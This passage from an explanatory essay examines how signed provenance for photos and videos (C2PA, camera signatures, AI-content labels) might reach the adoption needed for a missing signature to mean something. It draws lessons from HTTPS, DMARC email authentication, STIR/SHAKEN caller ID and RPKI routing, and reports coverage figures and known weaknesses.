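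In this example, a subsidy paying a little over 40% of everyone's costs would remove the point where adoption stalls, and everyone would eventually sign. The subsidy could then end, because an unsigned picture would be worthless and even the photographer with the highest costs would do better to keep signing.

Defaults can do the same by making signing free and automatic for some users, as Google has done for owners of the Pixel 10. If defaults covered 40% of genuine pictures, adoption would stall at about 63%, but if they covered 51%, everyone else would sign too. These figures come from invented costs, but they illustrate how a small increase in default signing can matter a lot near the threshold and very little elsewhere.

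Ozment and Schechter list several other ways to get adoption started. The most forceful is a legal mandate. A partial mandate covers just enough users to reach the tipping point. Visa and Mastercard, for example, required online merchants to use HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol. HTTPS became common among shops and banks, but this did not lead to widespread adoption across the rest of the web then. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 of the certificates that servers needed for HTTPS, compared with 40 million registered .com names.

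Adoption is easier to start inside a single organisation. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. SSH, a protocol for logging in to distant computers securely, spread in a similar way, because people mostly use it to reach their own employer's servers. An organisation that switched got nearly the full benefit at once, whatever anyone else did. The SSH program on a user's computer also records which servers have proved their identity before and should therefore do so again. A news agency could do the same by requiring signatures from its own photographers and keeping a list of those whose cameras can sign.

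Their favoured solution for the wider internet was to let senders announce that they sign. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into computers' numerical addresses, and DNSSEC adds signatures to its entries. With DNSSEC, Alice's organisation could publish a signed statement that it signs all its email. Bob could then safely reject unsigned email in its name, while still accepting unsigned email from everyone else, without waiting for most of the world to adopt signing.

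DNSSEC also protects its entries from being removed unnoticed. Each participating domain keeps a signed list of the types of record it holds, and the level above it in the directory indicates whether the domain participates. If an attacker deletes a record, the list shows that it should be there.

But DNSSEC had its own trouble getting adopted. According to NLnet, a foundation that funds open internet technology, only about 6% of the top million domains had a complete chain of signatures in June 2022. NLnet blames this largely on the fact that somebody often has to pass a domain's key by hand to the operator of the level above, and it has funded software that automates this step. A public announcement can make a missing signature meaningful even when overall adoption is low, but the system for making announcements also has to be easy enough for people to use.

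### Why labels for AI content do not unravel

The signatures in these examples raise the value of the items that carry them. Labeling an image as AI-made often lowers its value, which gives people a reason to leave the label off.

Suppose a site has 700 human-made images and 300 AI-made ones. Viewers value a human-made image at 1 and an image they know to be AI-made at 0.6. If nobody uses labels, an image is worth 0.88 on average. Labeling an AI image cuts its value from 0.88 to 0.6, so people who post AI images lose by disclosing it.

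If half of the AI images get labels anyway, perhaps because some users are conscientious, the average value of an unlabelled image rises to 0.93, and if 90% get them, to 0.98. As more users label honestly, the reward for hiding AI use grows from 0.28 to 0.38. A mark of quality has the opposite effect, because each new signer makes silence less attractive to the others.

Penalties can offset this, but they may have to increase as compliance improves. Suppose a detector catches 60% of unlabelled AI images, and viewers then value them at 0.6. A fine of about 0.23 is enough to make labelling worthwhile when nobody else labels, but it has to be about 0.27 when nearly everyone else does.

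*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models whether creators disclose AI use on a platform such as YouTube that shares revenue with them. A creator can work without AI, use AI and label the result, or use AI and conceal it. Viewers value labelled content less, by an amount that varies between creators. If the platform detects concealed AI use, viewers value the content even less and the platform penalises the creator. Creators whose viewers most dislike AI avoid it, those whose viewers mind least disclose it, and some in between may conceal it.

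Their equations let us work out an example. Suppose AI matches human quality at half the cost, the detector is right 60% of the time, and viewers take a further 20% off when they learn of concealment. The platform keeps 30% of revenue, and human-made content costs half of what it earns. If the platform requires labels but sets no penalty, 51% of creators avoid AI, 26% conceal it and 23% disclose it. A penalty of about 11% of a human-made item's revenue eliminates concealment, leaving 64% who avoid AI and 36% who disclose it. The platform earns about 5% more, and creators as a group earn about 11% less, than they would with the detector alone and no disclosure rule.

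Wu and colleagues find that a disclosure rule maximises a platform's profit only when both the quality of AI content and its cost savings are in a middle range. If AI content is poor, the rule mainly discourages people from using AI, with too little benefit to viewers. If it is very good, labels reduce the value of content the platform wants. As AI improves, the best penalty under a disclosure rule falls from one that deters all concealment to zero. Creators as a group lose from the rule in every case, so they are unlikely to introduce one themselves.

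The model assumes that viewers never become suspicious of unlabelled content, which favours concealment. Viewers value an undetected AI item at its full quality however many creators are concealing AI use, which is an extreme form of the excessive trust that receivers showed in the laboratory. If viewers did discount unlabelled items, creators would gain less from concealment. But the discount would also hurt human creators, who couldn't escape it by pointing out that their work has no AI label, since AI users can leave the label off too.

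To stand out, human creators need a mark of their own, such as a camera signature. If half of the 700 human-made images on the site carried one and no AI image had any mark, the average value of an unmarked image would fall from 0.88 to about 0.82. The other photographers would then have more reason to sign.

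## How did websites, email, phone calls and internet routing make missing signatures count?

Camera signatures are too new to show whether adoption can become wide enough to make a missing signature suspicious. Websites, email, phone calls and internet routing offer better evidence. Engineers built all four without a reliable way to check who was at the other end and added signatures years later, so someone had to decide how to treat unsigned traffic.

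### Websites: warn once nearly everyone has a certificate

When a browser opens a site over HTTPS, the server presents a certificate for its domain name and signs part of the exchange with the matching private key. The two sides then encrypt everything they send. The user knows that she has reached the real example.com and that nobody between them can read or change the pages, though the owner of example.com may still be dishonest. The older protocol, HTTP, provides neither a signature nor encryption.

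In 2015, between 30% and 45% of the pages people opened in Chrome used HTTPS, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Site owners usually had to buy a certificate and install it by hand. In September 2015, Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates that software could install automatically. It issued its millionth certificate in March 2016, and by September 2018 it was issuing a million a day. ISRG (2025), the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, reports that the encrypted share of Firefox connections worldwide rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and has stayed there since. The US figure is close to 95%.

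Chrome treated unencrypted pages more strictly as they became rarer. The percentages below come from Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* (2018) and Thompson and colleagues.

| When | Pages opened over HTTPS | What Chrome did about the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42% on Android, 67% on ChromeOS | Google announced that it would eventually label them all |
| July 2018 | 76% on Android, 85% on ChromeOS | Showed "Not secure" in the address bar |
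| 2022 | Over 90% on every system except Linux | Offered an optional setting that warns before opening them |
| October 2026 | 97% to over 99%, counting public sites only (2025 figures) | Began warning by default before opening public ones |

Google first labeled only pages that collected passwords or card numbers. It then added pages where people typed in other data, and every HTTP page in Incognito mode. Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018) gave the remaining site owners five months' notice. Most pages still got only a mild label that year. Schechter (2018), in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators*, says HTTP use had previously been "too high" for a strong red warning on every page. From October 2018, the label turned red when someone entered data.

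In September 2018, Chrome also stopped showing the word "Secure" beside HTTPS addresses, a label that had marked sites with a certificate. It then relied on warnings about sites without one, and an address with no warning was meant to be safe.

When the 2018 "not secure" label arrived, about 73% of page loads worldwide were encrypted, yet more than half of the million most popular sites were due to get the label, according to Duo's *Google marks popular sites as not secure for using HTTP*. These figures can both be right because the busiest sites had switched to encryption first. Users therefore saw the label much less often than you would expect from a count of sites, and how often they see a warning determines whether they still pay attention to it.

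Coverage reached 95% to 99% around 2020 and then levelled off. Thompson and colleagues found that private addresses, such as the 192.168.0.1 that opens the settings page of many home routers, made up by far the largest part of what was left. Millions of routers share that address, so no certificate authority can confirm who owns it. Excluding private addresses raised coverage from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. The Chrome team exempted them from the new warning and tested the warning on a small share of users, half of whom saw it less than once a week.

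*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced the change for everyone in October 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that, in the early data, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week. Users can still click through the warning, and Chrome does not ask again about a site they visit at least every two weeks.

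Even at this coverage, hardly any of these warnings will coincide with an attack. Suppose attackers interfere with one connection in 100,000, always over HTTP. At 98% coverage, a missing certificate multiplies the odds of an attack by 50, to about one in 2,000. Chrome can justify a warning at those odds partly because the user can dismiss it with a single click.

The other justification does not apply to photographs, since a missing signature does not make a genuine photograph dangerous. DeBlasio and colleagues point out that any unprotected request gives an attacker a chance to insert malicious content. An unencrypted connection is therefore risky even if the site is genuine, and Chrome does not have to determine why the certificate is missing.

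HTTPS use on Android rose from 42% to 76% while Chrome was phasing in the labels, but free certificates were spreading over the same two years, so it is hard to say how much the labels contributed. They were clearly not enough to move every site to HTTPS, because progress stalled with them in place. Thompson and colleagues say that for many of the organisations still using HTTP, switching would not be especially hard and "simply has not received attention". Many of these organisations' sites used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an HTTPS page, too briefly for anyone to notice a label. The new warning also interrupts those visits.

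### Email: let each domain make its own promise

Anyone can type any address into the "From" line of an email. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) describes two technologies that let a receiving server check that address.

With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether a message came from one of them. But SPF checks a return address that servers exchange, which the reader normally never sees. A forger can put his own domain there, pass the check, and still show the reader a bank's address. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a digital signature that covers the text and some of the headers, including the visible "From" line. If a message has no DKIM signature, the receiver has the same problem Bob had with unsigned email from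 Alice, because the domain may not use DKIM.

The third technology, DMARC, deals with that problem. The domain owner publishes a policy at a fixed location in DNS, where any receiver can look it up. When a message arrives, the receiver checks whether it passes SPF or DKIM for the domain the reader will see. If it passes neither, the receiver consults the policy. The owner can request no action ("none"), ask the receiver to treat the message as suspect, usually by sending it to the spam folder ("quarantine"), or ask the receiver to refuse it ("reject").

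A "reject" policy is an advance commitment, a public and checkable statement by a source that everything it issues carries a mark. More precisely, the domain owner promises that every message will pass at least one of the two tests, so an unsigned message from a listed server is still acceptable. Suppose a bank publishes such a policy and 99.9% of its genuine mail passes. A forged message in the bank's name is then up to 1,000 times as likely to fail as a genuine one. That ratio doesn't depend on what other domains do.

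Länge and colleagues cite measurements showing that fewer than 5% of domains used DMARC before 2019. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that, from 2024, anyone sending their users 5,000 or more messages a day would have to set up SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC policy. Microsoft introduced similar rules in May 2025.

The rules had a large effect on email authentication. Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% drop, according to Google figures quoted in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* found that the share of the 1.8 million most popular domains with a valid DMARC record rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 52.1% in early 2026. Gmail began to increase its penalties in November 2025, and Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* warns that messages that break the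 rules may now be temporarily or permanently rejected.

But a policy of "none" satisfies all three companies, and many owners set nothing stricter. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, counted 458,467 domains in the top million with a DMARC record in July 2026. The owners of only 46.9% of them, about 215,000, asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail, and that share had fallen slightly over the previous month. The most common record, which 58,064 domains use word for word, has a policy of "none" and includes no request for reports of failures. Adoption is lower among less popular domains. DMARCguard (2026) cites a crawl of 73.3 million domains in which 14.9% had a record and 2.5% had a "reject" policy.

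Owners have good reason to hesitate, because a company's invoices, newsletters and support replies may go out through several contractors, and if one of them has the wrong settings, a "reject" policy will block real mail. Länge and colleagues advise starting with "none" plus reports and fixing whatever the reports reveal before moving to "reject". Most owners seem to stay at the first step for a long time. Of the 19,625 popular domains at that step in April 2025, 968 (about 5%) had reached the recommended final set-up by December.

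A domain owner's commitment can also leave some forgeries unblocked. The owner may ask receivers to reject mail from example.com that fails authentication but set the policy for its subdomains to "none", which lets a forger write from an invented address at support.example.com. A forger can also register a similar-looking domain and send mail that passes authentication. DMARC protects only the exact name, and someone reading quickly may not notice the difference.

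### Phone calls: lost signatures and signed robocalls

A caller's equipment can send a false number to caller ID, and fraudsters use this to imitate banks and neighbours. In 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered phone companies to adopt the STIR/SHAKEN standards on their internet-based networks. The company where a call starts signs the caller's number and adds one of three levels of attestation. At level A, the company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. At level B, it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. At level C, it can vouch only for where the call entered its network, which is typical for calls from abroad.

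In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share yet in TransNexus' monthly series (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). TransNexus sells call-authentication software and draws its figures from hundreds of phone companies that use it. Level A accounted for 33.8% of calls, up from 25.2% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025).

Many calls that arrive unsigned were probably signed when they started. Older switched networks can't carry signatures, so a single old link anywhere along the route removes the signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026) reports that the share of calls arriving signed had fallen to 42.7%, even though the number of companies authorised to sign was still rising. The company blamed the old links. TNS (2026), another telecoms firm, found that 85% of traffic between the largest US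 carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. A missing signature is therefore much more unusual on a call between two large carriers than on one between two small rural companies.

Some of the loss may be deliberate. In its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects that certain companies route calls over old links so that nobody can trace the calls back to them. A receiving company can't easily act on that suspicion, because honest calls that cross the same links lose their signatures too.

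The robocall figures suggest that a missing signature is currently weak evidence of a robocall. In August, 1.6% of calls signed at level A were robocalls, compared with 3.8% at level B and 7.8% at level C. Weighting these by volume gives about 2.9% for all signed calls. TransNexus puts the rate among all calls at 3.2%. If that figure includes unsigned calls, the rate among unsigned calls must be about 3.5%, and a missing signature multiplies the odds of a robocall by only about 1.1. If the same share of calls were signed but none of the signed calls were robocalls, a missing signature would more than double the odds.

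The multiplier is so low because around half of robocalls arrive signed, nearly the same share as for other calls. Many of those signatures may be accurate, since a firm can make thousands of unwanted calls from a number it has the right to use. Others look careless at best, since 71% of signed calls had level A among the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic. The FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) proposes stricter standards for attestation and measures to close loopholes. The FCC (2026) also notes that a false caller ID is not always a sign of fraud, because a business may lawfully display its main number on calls from another line.

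US regulators have mostly penalized companies rather than acting on single unsigned calls. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FCC cut off eight providers in November 2026 because they had ignored requests to help trace robocalls. The FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies from its database since January 2025. A provider has a registration to lose, and the FCC can judge it by its conduct over many calls and by whether it answers questions, so the FCC doesn't have to rely on the weak evidence in any one call.

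### Routing: why "not found" gets through

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks. Each announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. A network that announces another network's block, by mistake or on purpose, can receive traffic meant for the real holder.

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of IP addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce the block and the smallest piece of it that network may announce separately. Other networks collect these records and check each announcement against them. An announcement that matches a record is "valid". If a record covers the block but names a different network, or the announced piece is too small, the announcement is "invalid", and networks that enforce RPKI drop the route. If no record covers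 the block, the announcement is "not found", and a router accepts the route "as if RPKI never existed", in the words of Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*.

Records first covered more than half of routes under IPv4, the older and more common address system, in May 2024, according to NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024). In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, 37.7% were not found and 2.0% were invalid, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). By July, coverage was 67% across IPv4 and the newer IPv6 combined, according to Ipregistry. Part of the recent growth came from China's national registry, which began publishing records for the country's major internet providers in April 2026. This raised Chinese coverage from 4% to 81%, according to the network-monitoring company Kentik.

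A network that rejected "not found" routes in February would have lost more than a third of the IPv4 table, nearly all of it legitimate. Its customers would have lost access to large parts of the internet and could have regained it by switching to a less strict competitor. Even at 99% coverage, the rule would cut off one route in a hundred. Chrome can let its user decide whether to go ahead, but a router handles traffic for thousands of people and can't offer them that choice.

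The "invalid" verdict is useful much earlier. As soon as a holder publishes a record, every network that enforces RPKI will drop a rival announcement of that block, no matter how many other blocks have no record. The record works as an advance commitment, like a "reject" policy in email, and carries the same risk. Kentik reports that when North Korea published records for its four blocks of addresses, an error in them took the whole country offline.

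A passed RPKI check can also mislead, because it covers only the network at the origin of a route. An attacker who invents a path ending in the authorised network's number can still get the verdict "valid".

### Can photos and videos follow the web?

On the web, HTTPS coverage rose first and the default changed afterwards. Chrome put a mild label on pages without HTTPS when roughly three-quarters to five-sixths of pages used it, and interrupted users only when coverage reached 97% or more. Phone signatures and routing records, at about 55% and 67%, are below both levels, and calls and routes without them normally still go through. Four systems are too few to establish a general pattern, but these fit the odds rule, in which harsher responses need higher coverage.

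A photo app could copy the approach and label every picture that has no readable credentials. At 97% coverage, a missing signature would multiply the odds that a picture is fake by about 33. If 1% of pictures were fake, an unsigned one would have a 25% chance of being fake. That is enough to justify a caution, as long as the wording doesn't imply that the picture is fake.

Getting to 97% would be harder than it was for the web. A site owner who installs a certificate today protects every page on the site, including those from 2009, but a camera can't retroactively sign a photograph taken in 2009. An archive could add its own signature now, but that would show only that the archive vouches for the picture. Exempting old photographs from the label wouldn't help much, because a forger could claim that his fake was old.

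Chrome could also recognise from their addresses which sites had no way of getting a certificate. You can't reliably tell from an unsigned photo file whether it came from a phone that couldn't sign. Pictures also lose signatures on the way, as phone calls do. A browser connects directly to the site and can request HTTPS before it accepts anything else, while someone who receives a forwarded picture may have no contact with its source. The phone network is therefore probably a better guide than the web to photo signing partway through adoption, when more and more companies sign but many signatures still fail to arrive.

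Gmail's rules suggest a smaller first step. Without waiting for all email to be signed, Google required signatures from senders above a fixed volume, who could be expected to have technical staff, if they wanted to reach Gmail users. A video platform could do the same for advertisers or for accounts with very large audiences, where it could count how many complied.

### Can they follow email?

Advance commitments avoid the long wait for coverage, but they work only if software can tell whose commitment to look up. Every email must have a "From" address and every route announcement must specify a block of addresses, both in a form that software can read. A photo file does not have to name its supposed source.

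Suppose a news agency promises to sign every picture it publishes. If a forger posts a fake under the agency's name, the missing signature is evidence that the picture isn't the agency's. That evidence disappears if he credits the fake to an anonymous passer-by, who never promised to sign anything. Commitments to sign can therefore expose impersonation, but not invented pictures that claim no particular source. Many harmful fakes do involve impersonation, such as a false statement from a central bank or a false report with a broadcaster's logo.

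In those cases the claim is usually in the caption, the logo or the speaker's face. A person can recognise it and look up the source's policy, but software will sometimes miss it or detect a claim that isn't there. The policy also needs an agreed location, as in email, and a clear scope. "We sign our photographs" is of little use if it leaves out the regional offices, or if nobody knows when the practice began. The many DMARC records set to "none" suggest that organisations are willing to announce a signing policy but put off making it binding.

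Copies can also lose their signatures, even when the sender keeps a promise to sign everything. If a broadcaster signs every clip but only 30% of the copies in circulation still have a readable signature, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by at most about 1.4. Email has a milder form of the same problem, since a forwarded message may arrive from a server that isn't on the original domain's SPF list.

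Routing avoids this loss because the signed record stays in a public repository, where any network can fetch it, rather than travelling with the announcement. A broadcaster could likewise keep a signed copy of everything it releases in a public archive and promise that the archive is complete. A viewer who doubted a clip could then search the archive using a watermark or a fingerprint, even if her copy had lost its credentials. If the search tool reliably recognised cropped and recompressed copies, finding nothing would be strong evidence that the broadcaster had never released the clip, though it could still be a genuine recording that somebody leaked.

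## How many photos and videos still carry signed provenance when people see them?

Only partial counts exist for photographs, and the counts were made at different points between the camera and the screen. The best covers news sites, where about one image in 185 has a provenance manifest. By comparison, phone companies count how many calls arrive signed, and browser makers count encrypted page loads.

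### Which cameras sign

Very few cameras sign ordinary photos unless the owner does something first. According to Goedecke's *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, the Pixel 10 was the only phone that signed them by default in mid-2026. The table combines IPTC's July 2026 list of products with later details from Apple (2026), Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) and, for Nikon, SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (2026).

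| Device | What it signs | When |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Photos | By default |
| iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Photos from the main camera, under Apple's own scheme | Only in Reference mode |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 | Photos edited with AI | Never for ordinary photos |
| Sony Alpha 1, Alpha 9 III and some others | Still photos | With a licence |
| Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II | Photos | Through a system for news organisations |
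| Nikon Z6 III | Nothing, as of early 2026 | Nikon suspended signing after a security flaw |

Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony opened its scheme to individual photographers only in December 2026, and that they have to pay for it.

Apple's Reference Image, the biggest recent addition, arrived with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026. At launch, the feature was unavailable in China, and people in the EU could view reference images but not take them, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026).

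In Reference mode, the camera sensor signs the pixel values before the phone's operating system receives them. A separate security chip signs a few other details, such as the focal length. The phone also gets a signed time from Apple about every 15 minutes and requests another just after the shot, to show that the photo was taken between the two times. It then sends this "secure digital negative" to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which develop it into a viewable picture. Apple says nobody, including Apple, can see the picture during processing.

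Apple did not build this on C2PA. Its main objection is that C2PA cameras sign at the end of processing, so anyone who takes over the phone's software can change the picture before it is signed. Apple also objects that C2PA can tie a photo to a device or a person, though this does not apply well to the Pixel 10, which uses each key to sign only one image.

In InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers object that a real sensor can photograph a screen. Sony says its cameras can detect this by checking whether the subject is three-dimensional.

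*Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) welcomes the feature but sees unanswered questions. Gregory works at WITNESS, a human rights group that began building similar tools about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from Syria as fake. A signature helps a witness accused of faking footage even if nobody else uses one.

Reference Image barely helps anyone infer that a photo without a signature is fake. The mode is optional, so most iPhone 18 Pro photos will not have a reference image. Even when one exists, it appears in the Photos app beside the ordinary photo, and someone who forwards only the ordinary photo presumably doesn't send the proof with it.

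Any estimate of how many new photos start out signed involves guesswork, because the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says "millions of people" have the Pixel 10 but gives no exact count. Suppose 20 million of the roughly five billion phones in use sign by default, and their owners take as many pictures as everyone else. About 0.4% of new phone photos would then start out signed. If there were also 60 million iPhone 18 Pros and their owners used Reference mode for every shot, the figure would be 1.6%. Dedicated cameras would add little, because people take most photos with phones. Even if either estimate were three times too low, it would still be far below the 56% coverage needed for a missing signature to justify the call in the earlier example of an editor deciding whether to phone a photographer.

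### From the editing desk to the news page

Photoshop can preserve a signed photo's history by leaving the camera's record in place and adding its own signed record, according to Goedecke. Saving the photo in a program that does not support C2PA breaks or removes the signature. Photo Mechanic, which many press photographers use to sort and caption their pictures, still lacked C2PA support in February 2026, when its maker told users that support was in development but gave no release date, according to SoftwareSeni.

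Nobody seems to have measured how many signatures editing destroys in practice. In the laboratory test described earlier, no C2PA signature survived recompression and cropping, which suggests that editing removes nearly all signatures unless the software signs the picture again.

Publishing adds another round of processing. A news site usually makes several sizes of each picture, and IPTC tells publishers to sign every one. The site then hands the files to a content delivery network (CDN), a company that stores copies close to readers and often shrinks them further. Most CDNs have a setting that preserves metadata, but the publisher has to turn it on.

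Provenance is even harder to preserve in video. In September 2026 Sony and Reuters demonstrated what they called the world's first near-live system that keeps credentials through editing, packaging and distribution (Priestley, 2026, *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*). A few broadcasters sign routinely, and IPTC reports that one in Japan has done so for a year.

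IPTC also runs the best available count of published news images that carry signed provenance. Once a month its crawler visits several hundred news sites and downloads the main image from up to 20 recent articles on each. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists the results for 1 July 2026, when 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, had a manifest. OpenAI had signed six of them, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two.

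No camera maker appears on that list. A photo signed by a camera and then edited in Photoshop would probably count under Adobe, so at most a few of the 6,845 images still had a signature from the moment of capture. Thirteen of the 15 manifests were valid. One certificate had expired, and one image had changed after signing, which IPTC says is typically caused by a CDN.

A missing manifest meant very little on those sites. The 0.22% figure can serve as an upper bound on coverage among genuine photos, since OpenAI's images inflate it. At that coverage, if an editor thinks an image has a 10% chance of being fake, the odds rule raises that chance to only 10.02% when the editor finds no manifest.

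In its latest run, from 1 November, IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports manifests on 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 sites, or about 40 images. At that rate, the same editor's 10% would become 10.05%. The share has more than doubled in four months, but IPTC has also added publishers to the list, and with so few signed images, a couple of sites could account for most of the increase.

Four of the 40 were on IPTC's own site, and all four failed validation, according to the site's results page (IPTC, 2026). The page doesn't give a cause. IPTC signs its images with an approved certificate and has passed C2PA's conformance tests, so an ordinary newsroom should expect some failures too.

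Manifests are rare partly because news sites strip all metadata from most images. In September 2026, 89.3% of the images had no embedded metadata, not even the camera settings that almost every digital camera writes into a file. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) compares this with 80% in a 2018 study by another group, which sampled pages differently. If publishers removed manifests as often as they remove other metadata, only about 11% of photos would carry one even if every camera signed its photos. A missing signature would then raise the chance that an image is fake from 10% to 11%.

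Some publishers have started keeping image metadata they used to remove. USA Today kept credits on none of its images in 2019 and on 95% in the latest comparison. But across four runs in 2026, eighteen publishers stopped keeping any metadata, while only nine that had kept none began keeping some.

Goedecke says that FotoForensics, a site where people upload pictures they want to examine, receives about 600 signed images a year out of 900,000, or 0.07%, and that nearly all the signed ones are AI-generated. People upload pictures they have doubts about, so the sample is not typical, but the result is consistent with IPTC's.

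### What platforms keep and what they show

Many people first see a picture or video on social media, after the platform has made its own compressed copy. In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers anything, and they had to open the video's description to see it.

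The Post tested only one clip, which came from an AI tool rather than a camera. But it checked whether the manifest itself survived, which is what matters for coverage, and found that it survived in none of the eight cases.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has run two larger tests of a different question, whether platforms label AI content. For the first, in October 2025, it published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

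For the second, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. Some failures began before the upload, because Meta did not seem to be attaching Content Credentials to the output of its own AI site. Results also depended on the device used for the upload.

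These percentages are labelling rates, though people sometimes cite them as survival rates for credentials. A platform can read a manifest during upload, add an AI label, and then discard the manifest with the original file. It can also recognise AI content from a watermark or because the content was made with the platform's own generator. So LinkedIn's 67% doesn't mean that two-thirds of signed camera photos reach LinkedIn users with their signatures intact. The most useful test here would be to follow a batch of signed camera photos through the same platforms, but no comparable audit has done this.

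The audits do help estimate how much a missing label lowers the chance that an image is AI-made. If Instagram labels 14% of AI images and never mislabels a real one, seeing no label lowers a 10% chance to 8.7%. On LinkedIn, the same 10% chance would fall to 3.5%. Both figures assume that the image, if AI-made, came from a mainstream generator like those in the audit, and a careful forger would use a different one.

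Even an intact manifest doesn't help viewers unless they can see it. LinkedIn puts a small "cr" symbol on posts with valid credentials, and YouTube can tell viewers that a video was "captured with a camera". But Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read the data and sometimes use it only internally. Browser add-ons don't solve the problem, because they have so little to display. The photography site PetaPixel tried one for two weeks in May 2025 and called it "mostly useless", since almost no photos online had Content Credentials. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* blames the rollout rather than the add-on.

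### When the surviving signature is misleading

Honest signatures are so rare that a small number of misleading ones can make signatures much less useful as evidence. Excluding OpenAI's six images, coverage in the July crawl was at most 0.13%. At that level, a signature would stop being evidence of authenticity once about one in 760 fakes was signed.

Nikon added signing to the Z6 III in August 2025, suspended it after the forgery described earlier, and had not restored the service by early 2026, according to SoftwareSeni. It also revoked every certificate. Revocation was the right response to the forgeries, but it invalidated the signatures of honest owners, who had no other way to sign in the camera. You therefore can't infer anything about the photographer from a missing or failed signature on a Z6 III photo.

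The Pixel has had a similar problem. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) shows an AI-generated picture with a valid credential from the Pixel Camera app, which holds C2PA's highest security rating. Buchanan argues that Google cannot fully fix the weakness in phones it has already sold. A credential on a stranger's Pixel photo therefore gives an editor good evidence that the photo isn't a casual fake, but weaker evidence that it isn't a skilled forgery.

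Other attacks exploit how people interpret marks, without breaking the cryptography. Young and colleagues call these "reversal" attacks, because they make a genuine picture look synthetic or a synthetic one look genuine. Suppose somebody uses an AI tool to retouch a patch of sky in a real photograph of a minister at a protest. The tool accurately records an AI edit, a platform reduces that record to an "AI" label, and viewers conclude that the minister was never there. Young and colleagues want checking tools to show which parts of a picture were edited and, where possible, to include thumbnails of earlier versions. They also want platforms to keep the full record so that people can look it up.

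A single file can also carry two marks that contradict each other. For *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, researchers at Case Western Reserve University and UCLA generated 500 images with an open model and added an invisible watermark identifying them as AI-made. They signed copies with a manifest that mentioned only an edit in a photo program. The manifest was valid because C2PA's rules allow a signer to leave out the field that discloses AI generation. A tool would report an ordinary edited photo if it read only the manifest, and an AI image if it read only the watermark.

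The researchers' remedy is to run both checks and compare the results. Their combined check put all 3,500 test files in the right category, including files that they had compressed, cropped or passed through a simulated screenshot before signing. But they made every test file from the same 500 AI images, so the result shows only that software can reliably read which marks a file has and notice when they conflict. It does not show that the software can tell a real photograph from a fake, and a forger who removes the watermark first leaves no conflict to notice. Still, the check takes little effort, and the researchers say no existing verification service performs it.

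### Should real photos come first?

Many of the signatures people can find today are on AI images, and several writers think the industry should have started with genuine photos instead. An AI label identifies only the images of people who aren't trying to hide their use of AI, while photographers with genuine pictures have good reason to keep the signatures on them. IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025) states, "Proving what's real is easier than detecting what's fake". PetaPixel criticises Samsung for signing a photo only if the owner edits it with AI.

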